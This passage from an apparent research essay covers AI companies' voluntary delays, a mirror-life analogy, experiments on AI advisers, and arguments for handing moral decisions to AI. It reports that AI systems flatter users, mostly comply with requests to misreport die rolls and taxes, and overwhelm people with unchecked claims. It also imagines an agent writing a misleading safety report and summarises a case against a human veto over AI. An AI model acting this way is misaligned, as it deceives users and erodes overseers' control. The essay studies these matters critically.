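The accord has some substance. Outside auditors and board committees give someone inside each company a duty to notice trouble, and the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". At a meeting with the White House on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).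 The United States also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The US government refused to slow down, but it was willing to take steps that required little and did not affect anyone's place in the race.

Congress could have overruled the president's preference but did not. In September, Garekar described it as divided and inactive on AI, and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. The Associated Press reports that the Democrats, who will control Congress from 2027, want to set limits and may find some Republican support. If they pass a strong law, the institutions will seem in hindsight to have been only slow, but if they fail with most of the public already on their side, the problem is probably more than a lack of time.

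### What Anthropic did alone, and what it asked of everyone

Anthropic's stock listing raised about $81 billion. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and similar work, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also put off the full internal use of one advanced model and suspended the general release of some newer ones. In October, it had agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluate its safety practices.

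The most informative measure is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Anthropic decided to try a 14-day wait on its own, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race.

Amodei chose a 14-day wait for his own company, less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum he would impose on everybody. His beliefs about the danger are the same in both cases, and only the behaviour of rivals differs. This is the closest the record comes to changing one condition while keeping the rest fixed, and it supports the competition view. However, Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen it, and 60 days may be more than he would really choose, since people often ask for more in a negotiation than they expect to get.

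### How much did holding back cost?

The more a company gives up by holding back, the stronger the evidence against the competition view. Accounts of how much companies gave up differ widely. Amodei considers six weeks a long delay in such a close race, and if Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

Lifland (2026) gives a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimate that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. They think their model slightly understates the effect. On this estimate, the delay uses up about 3 per cent of a three-month lead, a loss almost any company could accept. The delay also gives people outside Anthropic very little extra time,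 although the company can still use the six weeks to protect its model from theft.

They rate the waiting periods more highly. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait from now on, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Even a five-month delay is less than half the shorter period Amodei asked for in September, though he also wants officials to be able to extend the wait and block unsafe models, which could add much more delay.

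Lifland thinks a slowdown of a year or two would not be enough. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree to slow down. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement depends on how hard alignment is, a technical question, and on whether the Chinese government would respond to a pause by pausing too, which nobody has tested.

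Anthropic seems to have given up more in an earlier decision. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that the company held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be the longest delay in this record, as the others lasted from under two weeks to six weeks or somewhat more. All of these delays were about as long as the leads that companies hold over each other, or shorter, and no company has yet held back long enough to let a rival get clearly ahead. Companies seem to use their lead to make time for caution, which is roughly what they should do under the new version of Anthropic's policy.

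### Motives that outsiders cannot see

Almost everything known about these delays comes from the companies. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders did not see the original November date for Anthropic's training run and will not see the day it begins. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger takes the disclosure as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, but he objects that the company presented the same fact as a risk before the listing and as leadership after it. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

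A reader of StanislavKrym's post drew the opposite conclusion and argued that moving researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. Both may be right. Suppose two executives each delay a model by six weeks, one because he fears what it might do and the other because he expects customers to pay more for a product with a careful reputation. If their companies publish the same announcement, readers can't tell the two motives apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company and sometimes does not, and that events sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. He also thinks its racing to stay ahead leads others to race.

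OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on superintelligence has a similar weakness. The company suggested measuring models partly by how well they predict text, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from internal code. It also reports that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming dates and checking whether the safety work took place, although they cannot read motives.

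There are also very few cases. Most come from two companies in one country within a single year, and those two talk about danger more than most companies do. Companies are more likely to announce the launches they postpone than the warnings they overrule, so the public record may make them look more careful than they are.

### The scientists who stopped early

Biologists have faced a comparable choice under much weaker competition. Most of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. Scientists might one day be able to build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala and colleagues warned that the defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that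 it could spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

They did this before anyone had been harmed and when the technology was probably at least ten years away. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to build mirror cells, and making the first one would have made a scientist famous, but they gave up that prospect after thinking the matter through. So people can recognize a danger from argument alone and act on it, which is more than a pessimist about human nature would expect. The desire for status may even have helped, since the scientists earned respect for their warning.

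The mirror bacteria case was easier than AI in nearly every way. Only a few laboratories could have done the work, and they depended on a few funders. No company had a product to sell, and no government believed that its rival would use mirror bacteria to dominate the world. Scientists could also forbid only the last, dangerous steps and keep studying mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful in medicine, whereas an AI company that stops at the equivalent point gives up what its investors are paying for.

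The comparison fits the view that competition causes much of the damage, but it cannot separate the effect of competition from other differences, because the biologists also had more time and a clearer picture of the harm. Their restraint has not faced a hard test either. It is easy to promise not to build something that nobody can build yet, and Anthropic's first pledge to pause was also a promise of this kind. The harder test will come if a laboratory gets close to making a mirror bacterium and a company offers to fund the remaining work.

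## What trials of AI thinking aids show

An executive or official deciding in 2026 whether to hold back could have asked an AI system for advice. Researchers have measured how AI systems affect people's judgement when used as mediators, forecasting assistants, personal advisers, persuaders and agents that carry out instructions. Most participants were ordinary adults who signed up for online studies and had little at stake. None of these trials tested decisions by the leaders of AI companies or states.

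### Writing a statement that a group can accept

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Groups of about five British adults used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

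1. Each person wrote a short opinion in private.
2. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them.
3. The machine used these predictions to hold a simulated election, which decided what to show the group.
4. The group ranked the statements, and each person privately criticised the winner.
5. The machine wrote new statements that took account of the criticisms, and the group ranked those too.

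In all, 5,734 people took part in the experiments. In 75 of the groups, the researchers trained one member to write statements that competed with the machine's, and promised that member a generous bonus for each one the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer on average, and people tended to like longer statements, but they still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length.

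Group members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers found the same in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put work into it, the researchers gave another 245 people some revised statements that used their criticisms and some that ignored them. These people ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

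The machine searches for wording that it predicts everyone will accept. It is therefore designed to please people, but siding with one person would not please a group of five who disagree. Like a deliberative poll, it can still leave people agreeing on a mistake, because the method does not check whether a statement is true or wise.

A later review by the machine's developers, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), reports that the machine gave minority views fair weight at first but too much weight after processing the criticisms. The extra weight could protect a lone member who has noticed a danger, but it could also reward anyone who learns to exaggerate their objections.

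*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would help run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A government that used AI to help consult the public about AI could therefore lose many of the critics it most needed to hear, which would make any agreement look broader than it was.

A negotiation between two AI companies over a joint delay would be harder to mediate than a group discussion of the voting age. The people who discussed the voting age had no secrets to protect and nothing to gain if the talks failed. The results are therefore better evidence that a mediator can find existing agreement than that it can create agreement between rivals.

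### Forecasting with a good adviser and a bad one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about future events, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. Some could consult an AI assistant instructed to forecast as the best human forecasters do, by breaking a problem into parts, distinguishing degrees of doubt and looking for errors in its own reasoning. Others had an assistant told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A comparison group had a weaker AI that gave no forecasts.

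Both stronger assistants improved people's accuracy, by 24 to 28 per cent. One question had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the bad one by 29 per cent. The exact figures are not very reliable because there were only six questions.

Surprisingly, even the bad assistant helped. Any conversation about probabilities may make people more careful, or the assistant may have supplied useful facts despite its instructions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show how much better the assistants were than no help, because every participant had some kind of AI.

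The researchers also found no consistent sign that people who consulted the same AI made the same mistakes, which they had feared would make averaging the forecasts less helpful. Six questions are too few to rule this out, but the result is weak evidence against the worry that a few similar AI systems would make everyone think alike.

AI forecasting has improved since then. Forethought judged that the systems of early 2026 were already as good as strong human forecasters. If that is right, many users would do best to accept the AI's forecast, and their own contribution would be to choose the question and decide what to do with the answer.

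Forecasting is an unusually favourable test because participants could earn money by being right, and their forecasts could eventually be checked against what happened. A manager deciding whether to release an AI system may earn more by launching it than by judging the risk correctly, and if any fault is rare, he may never learn that he took a foolish risk.

### Advice that takes the user's side

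People often ask AI for advice while hoping for a particular answer. This makes sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a danger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on sycophancy. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 people.

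In a comparison of 11 AI models with human advisers, the models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged that all of these posters behaved badly, but the models sided with the posters in 51 per cent of cases.

In one experiment, 800 people recalled one of their own real quarrels and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The AI flattered half of them and disapproved of what the other half had done. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people imagined being in someone else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who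 had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery.

When people were told that the advice came from an AI, they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

The flattering replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how such omissions can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose a manager is 50 per cent sure that a fault in his company's AI system is minor. If it is minor, 80 per cent of test reports will look reassuring, compared with 40 per cent if it is serious. Each reassuring report is therefore twice as likely if the fault is minor, so after five in a row he should be about 97 per cent sure that it is minor.

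This reasoning is correct if somebody picked the five reports at random. But suppose his AI assistant searched a hundred reports for ones that fitted what he seemed to believe. Even if there were a serious fault, about 40 of the hundred would be reassuring, so he learns almost nothing from the five he saw. He should still be 50 per cent sure, although none of the reports he read was false. In an experiment where people had to discover a rule from examples, ordinary AI models had much the same effect as a model explicitly told to confirm what the user thought.

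Companies build flattering models partly for commercial reasons. They train models to give answers that users like. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to come back. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar preference. Its participants rated the most flattering AI 4.47 out of 5 for respect on average, and an objective one 3.66. A company that trains its models on such ratings will tend to make them more flattering even if nobody there intends it.

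### When a flattering adviser still helps

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved of the user with one that disapproved. They had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so, as they acknowledge, their experiments cannot show whether flattery made people worse or criticism made them better.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without advice, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter them more.

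The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's first leaning, giving about eight arguments for it for every five against. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together on average after using it than those who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the results, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Results for the tasks with moral choices did not differ significantly from the rest.

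The likely reason is that even biased advice can contain something new. A person who leans towards a risky investment has probably thought of most of the arguments for it. Eight more arguments for it may hardly affect her, while five against it may include one she had missed. People who used the chatbot were also 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

The more flattering chatbot moderated people's choices less than the ordinary one did, but it did not make those choices significantly more extreme than they were without advice. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, which seems to conflict with the finding that users prefer flattery. These findings could both be true if people like a moderate amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. They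 tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a biased adviser is worse than none. They are less reassuring for tasks without a correct answer, where people moved towards the middle and became more confident. Moving towards the middle is an improvement only if the person's first leaning was too extreme. If someone was right to refuse a dangerous plan, becoming half willing to accept it would not improve their judgement.

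Another difference between the two sets of experiments is that people in the quarrels were judging something they had already done, and admitting fault would have hurt their pride. People doing the 30 tasks had not yet acted, so they had nothing to defend. AI advice may therefore help a manager more before he has promised investors a launch date than after.

### Getting a machine to cheat

An AI adviser leaves the decision to the user, but many people now let AI systems carry out tasks for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether delegating tasks to AI affects honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes would earn 60, so participants could gain about 25 cents by lying.

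Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. They got almost the same results in two studies with 1,398 participants in total.

| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported them | 95% |
| The person told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
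| The person chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| The person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by most people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Somebody who writes "when I roll a two, report a six" cannot avoid noticing the lie. If he instead turns a dial towards profit, the machine works out the dishonest method, and he can claim, even to himself, that he only set a goal.

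A second part of the problem is that AI systems comply with requests to cheat more often than humans do. In later studies, people gave written instructions to either a human or an AI system. In the die task, they did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. But when they asked for outright cheating, the AI systems usually complied and the humans usually refused, even though refusing cost them money. The pattern was the same in a task where people declared income that would be taxed for the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, and AI systems about 60 to 95 per cent.

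A general reminder about fairness did little to stop most of the AI systems from misreporting. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions, worked best, but someone would have to write a new ban for every task. The researchers used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced, so newer models may refuse more or less often.

These results matter for AI companies because their managers increasingly give work to AI agents. Suppose a manager tells an agent to prepare a safety report and get the model approved by Friday. A misleading report would serve that goal, even though the manager didn't ask for one and might be ashamed to ask an engineer, who might refuse. A company could reduce this danger by requiring managers to state exactly how an agent should treat bad test results, since people were far more honest when they had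 to spell out the rule.

### Arguing faster than people can check

An AI system may also argue for a position of its own, or for one held by whoever controls it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average change relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

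| Persuader | Points moved towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. They lost to the AI, and lost again after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

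The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

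Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. The same ability to persuade can therefore correct errors or spread them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and other research in which it persuaded people to give them up. A well-known example of the latter is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them.

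This is some of the best evidence for Dai's fear that people are easy to manipulate, but the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation is therefore unlikely to permanently change someone's politics, though an AI chatbot can talk to the same person every day.

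A short-lived change of mind may still cause a permanent mistake. Among people who first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. If all nine members of a board opposed a risky launch, and each independently had a 48 per cent chance of being won over, the chance of a majority voting to launch would be about 45 per cent. If each had a 30 per cent chance, it would be about 10 per cent. Real directors would know more about the subject than these participants and would talk to each other, but they vote only once, so doubts that returned six months later would come too late to stop the launch.

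The finding about volume suggests that a board could defend itself by limiting an AI system's case for a launch to one page and asking someone independent to check every claim on it. Twelve claims are much easier to check than 37. The limit would also slow down an honest system with a lot to explain, but a board making an irreversible decision can usually take the extra time.

Another danger, which Hackenburg and colleagues point out, is that the companies that build persuasive AI systems could decide which positions those systems argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. An official who asked an AI whether to regulate its maker would therefore have particular reason for caution.

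### What happens to people's own skill

All the gains described so far were measured while people had access to the AI or soon afterwards. People who rely on an aid for years may get worse at judging without it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Y. J. Chen and colleagues in which AI raised productivity in the short run but reduced longer-run gains. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports a similar problem in social interaction. People used to an adviser that always agrees may find it harder to tolerate colleagues who disagree with them.

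The evidence is mixed. In the experiment with 30 tasks, people who used AI at least weekly benefited more than others from its moderating effect, though they may already have differed in other ways. After about eight hours of AI coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive, which suggests that learning from AI can be slow.

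How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often the aid fails. Suppose people make serious errors in 20 per cent of decisions, and an aid cuts this to 10 per cent. Suppose also that after years of relying on it, they would make serious errors in 30 per cent of decisions without it. They would still make fewer errors overall than before they had the aid, as long as it failed less than half the time. But it might fail most often on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to trust a more powerful AI system, because there would be few past cases to learn from and the aid's makers might benefit from a particular answer.

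### Does AI help people who want the truth?

One tentative conclusion is that AI helps people who want the truth and harms those who want permission. The table compares the experiments on that basis.

| Situation | What the person probably wanted | Was there a correct answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Accuracy, with a possible prize | Yes, after the event | More accurate |
| Tasks with a correct answer | The right answer | Yes | Slightly more accurate |
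| Tasks of moral or personal choice | A decision they could be happy with | Usually not | Less extreme and more confident |
| Personal quarrels | To have been in the right | Only other people's opinion | Less willing to make amends after flattery than after criticism |
| Reporting die rolls | Money without an obvious lie | Yes, but only they knew it | Much less honest |

The first two rows and the last two fit the pattern. The middle row fits less well, since people heard arguments against their first leaning and took some notice of them even on questions with no correct answer. No experiment here changed only what people wanted while keeping the AI and the question the same, so the pattern is a reasonable guess that still needs a direct test.

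The die experiment also suggests that wanting permission to cheat is not a fixed trait. The researchers assigned people at random in the first study, so those who used the dial were probably no greedier than those who reported their own rolls. Almost all of them would have been honest if cheating had required them to lie explicitly. The machine's design brought out a motive that most people otherwise kept under control. Decent people may therefore use AI dishonestly, but better-designed controls could make this less likely.

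In one experiment, AI also changed what people did for the better. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI that argued for the charity gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence. So AI can affect motives, or at least conduct, which we would not expect if the pessimistic view were right.

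But the AI achieved this by persuading people towards a goal that the researchers had chosen, rather than by helping them reflect and reach their own conclusions. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. Like the students who bought less meat, the donors gave up very little.

### A trial with people who make the decisions

A better test would use people whose work involves similar decisions, such as safety managers, product managers and board members at AI companies, and officials who work on technology. Each would receive a realistic file on a fictional AI system, including test results that pointed to a serious fault, and decide whether to release or delay it.

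The researchers would randomly assign half the participants an AI thinking aid. Within each half, they would randomly offer some people a large bonus for releasing on time and pay the rest the same amount whatever they chose. Before deciding, everyone would privately estimate the chance that the fault was serious, so that the researchers could separate what people understood from what they did about it.

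| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The aid improves estimates and decisions, with or without the bonus | The managers mainly lacked competence, and advice can help |
| The aid improves estimates, but people with the bonus release anyway | Advice does not overcome the incentive |
| The aid makes people with the bonus surer that the fault is minor | The aid is supplying excuses |

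Another group could get both the aid and the bonus, but know that an independent reviewer would read their estimates. If they delayed much more often, that would favour changing the rules over improving the advice.

If 40 per cent of people without the aid chose to delay, the trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent. It would need only about 100 in each group to detect a rise to 60 per cent. Far fewer than 400 people lead the main AI companies, so the trial would have to rely on more junior staff or ask each person to make several decisions.

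Managers might also behave better in an experiment than at work because they know they are being watched. A company could deal with this by using the aid for a random half of its minor releases. Outside evaluators, who already have access to some companies, could then judge each decision without knowing which ones involved the aid. A year later, they could also test the managers without the aid to see whether the managers' own judgement had suffered. The companies most willing to allow this would probably be those whose managers already listen to bad news, so a good result there would be weak evidence that the aid would work at other companies.

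## Whether AI can be trusted with moral questions no one can check

A trial can show whether an AI system helped a manager spot a fault, because people can check whether the fault is there. Nobody could run such a trial on how much a wild animal's pain should count, or on whether to fill other galaxies with digital minds. People disagree about these questions, and no later event will show who was right. Some writers would still leave these questions to AI, because they expect it to become better at ethics than people are.

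### The case for hand-off

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humanity should eventually hand off most high-stakes decisions to AI, instead of only taking its advice. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He has in mind AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they meet a better argument. His case has four main premises:

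1. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, while developers can build AI with moral aims in mind. AI could therefore become far more compassionate and honest than any human.
2. AI could become much more intelligent than people, and the future will bring very hard decisions, such as how to share out the resources of space.
3. Some of those decisions may come too fast for any human to make them well.
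4. People who learned the moral truth from an AI might not act on it.

The fourth premise is his reason for not simply keeping AI as an adviser. He points out that people who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely change their behaviour. The students who studied the ethics of meat fit this only partly, since they bought a little less of it afterwards. He adds that people have already made many of the moral changes they didn't mind making, so the errors left for AI to correct will mostly be ones that people want to keep.

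He therefore thinks a human veto would do harm, and compares it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But Carlsen's wins show everyone that he is the better player, and an AI that overruled people on ethics would have no such record.

He guesses that a future run on a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steers would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1 per cent of the best. He expects continued human control to produce a future nobody steers. On those figures, a hand-off with a 2 per cent chance of the best future would be worth more than human control, even if every other outcome were worthless.

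An example from population ethics shows how the gaps could be so large. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and another has a trillion with a welfare of 1 each. Totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, ranks the second world higher, by 1,000 billion to 800 billion. A critical-level theory counts a new life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the threshold is 5, the first world scores 750 billion and the second scores minus 4,000 billion. An AI that pursued the wrong theory with great skill could therefore produce an outcome that the right theory counts as a disaster.

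The same figures also strongly support patience. If taking longer raised the chance of the best future from 50 to 60 per cent, the gain would be at least ten times the entire supposed benefit of human control. Bentham's Bulldog could accept this, since he mostly leaves open when to hand off, but he worries that early steps to prevent a hand-off might prevent it forever.

### Six conditions

He would not hand over decisions to the AI systems of 2026. People should first look for the following:

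- strong evidence that the AI is not secretly scheming
- philosophical ability, including a willingness to hold views that people don't hold
- no wish to make its present values permanent
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- intelligence far beyond that of humans, before it takes most decisions
- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, followed by a period in which people take the major decisions in consultation with AI.

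People could test several of these fairly directly. A company's accounts would show whether an AI ran it competently, though a harmful business, such as a tobacco company, can also be run well. Philosophical ability is much harder to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans.

Much depends on that test. He asks how people would know that an AI's conclusions were objectively right and did not merely appeal to the AI. His answer is that they could ask it, once they were confident of its philosophical ability. If that confidence were misplaced, the AI's answer would be worthless too.

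### Losing a say, and getting it back

One objection to a hand-off to AI is that it would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds will probably be digital, so letting only humans decide would disenfranchise almost everyone. He argues that ordinary liberal principles would support giving digital minds the vote, which would amount to a hand-off because there could be so many of them. He also suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe. Finally, he finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions, in which case people would lose little by giving up their say to a better decision-maker.

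The first reply assumes that digital minds have experiences, which nobody can check either. If they have none, people would give up their power to systems that cannot benefit from it. Even if they do, someone who could copy a digital voter a billion times could win any election. Dividing up the universe is more attractive, since few people want to use distant galaxies. But humans would be too weak to enforce the agreement, so they would depend on the AI to keep it.

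A second objection is lock-in. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human rule can also be hard to escape, and that people have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. He wants AI systems that are wary of fixing any values permanently. If the hand-off comes early, he would like a legal procedure, similar to a constitutional convention, for taking power back.

This safeguard conflicts with his fourth premise. If people are likely to reject correct moral advice, they are also likely to take back control when the AI acts on it. An easily reversible hand-off would then achieve little more than advice does. An irreversible one would avoid this problem but leave people with no remedy if the AI were wrong. Forethought interviewed him about the choice between a reversible hand-off and one in which humanity binds itself in advance.

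### Why ethics may lag behind mathematics

Dai questions whether anyone could build the AI that this plan requires. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he rejects the idea that things will turn out fine if aligned AI systems do people's thinking for them. He fears that AI's philosophy will lag behind its science. If it does, the result could resemble one writer's vision of a humanity with the technology of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460.

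This is because developers often train AI by letting a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works best when they can easily tell success from failure, as they can with computer code. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a suitable language, such as Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even in mathematics, then, confidence in a model's results depends on being able to check them without relying on the model's claims.

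No one has a comparable way to check answers to the main questions in ethics. Logic can show that a moral theory contradicts itself, or that a conclusion follows from certain premises. In population ethics, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some implication that most people dislike, but these proofs cannot settle which implication to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit spent decades trying to persuade his colleagues of his account of ethics, and few agreed.

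Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, but not always. To confirm that a chess move is the best, a player has to consider the alternatives and the replies to them, which is about as hard as finding the move. Philosophical arguments may be similarly hard to check, because an argument that looks sound today may fail against an objection nobody has thought of yet.

This is why Dai wants a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he suggests that philosophy may be a slow but very general way of solving problems that people's experience hasn't prepared them for. A person who meets a strange moral case can notice that she is confused and start to reason, while a machine-learning system may generalize from its training more or less at random. Scientists have fairly good theories of why experiments and statistics lead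 to knowledge, but nobody has a comparable theory of why philosophical reasoning works when it does.

Without such a theory, developers don't know what to reward, so they cannot reliably train an AI to do good philosophy. They could easily give a higher score to an AI that reasoned badly but wrote well than to one that reasoned better. They also might not recognise good philosophy if an AI produced it, particularly if its conclusions were surprising.

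Hardly anyone seems to be working on this problem. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described discussing it with four people, whose views did not reassure him. One expected an aligned AI to make digital copies of human minds quickly and leave the philosophy to them. Another thought the problem would be easy, and had an idea for solving it but no time to publish it. The other two thought the problem mattered but spent most of their effort on other things.

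### Is philosophy really so different?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, the methods that automate science might also automate philosophy. But training depends on mistakes being corrected, whether or not the subject is called a science. Engineers who believed that two plus two made five would soon discover their mistake when their bridges fell down, while an AI with mistaken ethics and enough power might never face consequences that revealed its mistakes.

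A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that philosophers should seek more contact with reality. He said that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and that he expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking alone. He also held that good philosophy should make people stronger and more able to improve the world.

This is good advice for practical wisdom, such as knowing whom to trust or when a plan is too clever. It is less useful for finding out what is right, because the world often rewards people who do wrong. Many slave plantations made money for generations, and their owners learned nothing from the profits about whether slavery was just.

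### Ways to train a better philosopher

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that nobody can directly verify most philosophical answers. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that humanity could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if humanity could not, he thinks AI would probably get closer to the right answers than people do. He rates the models of 2026 above most philosophy undergraduates and somewhat below doctoral students.

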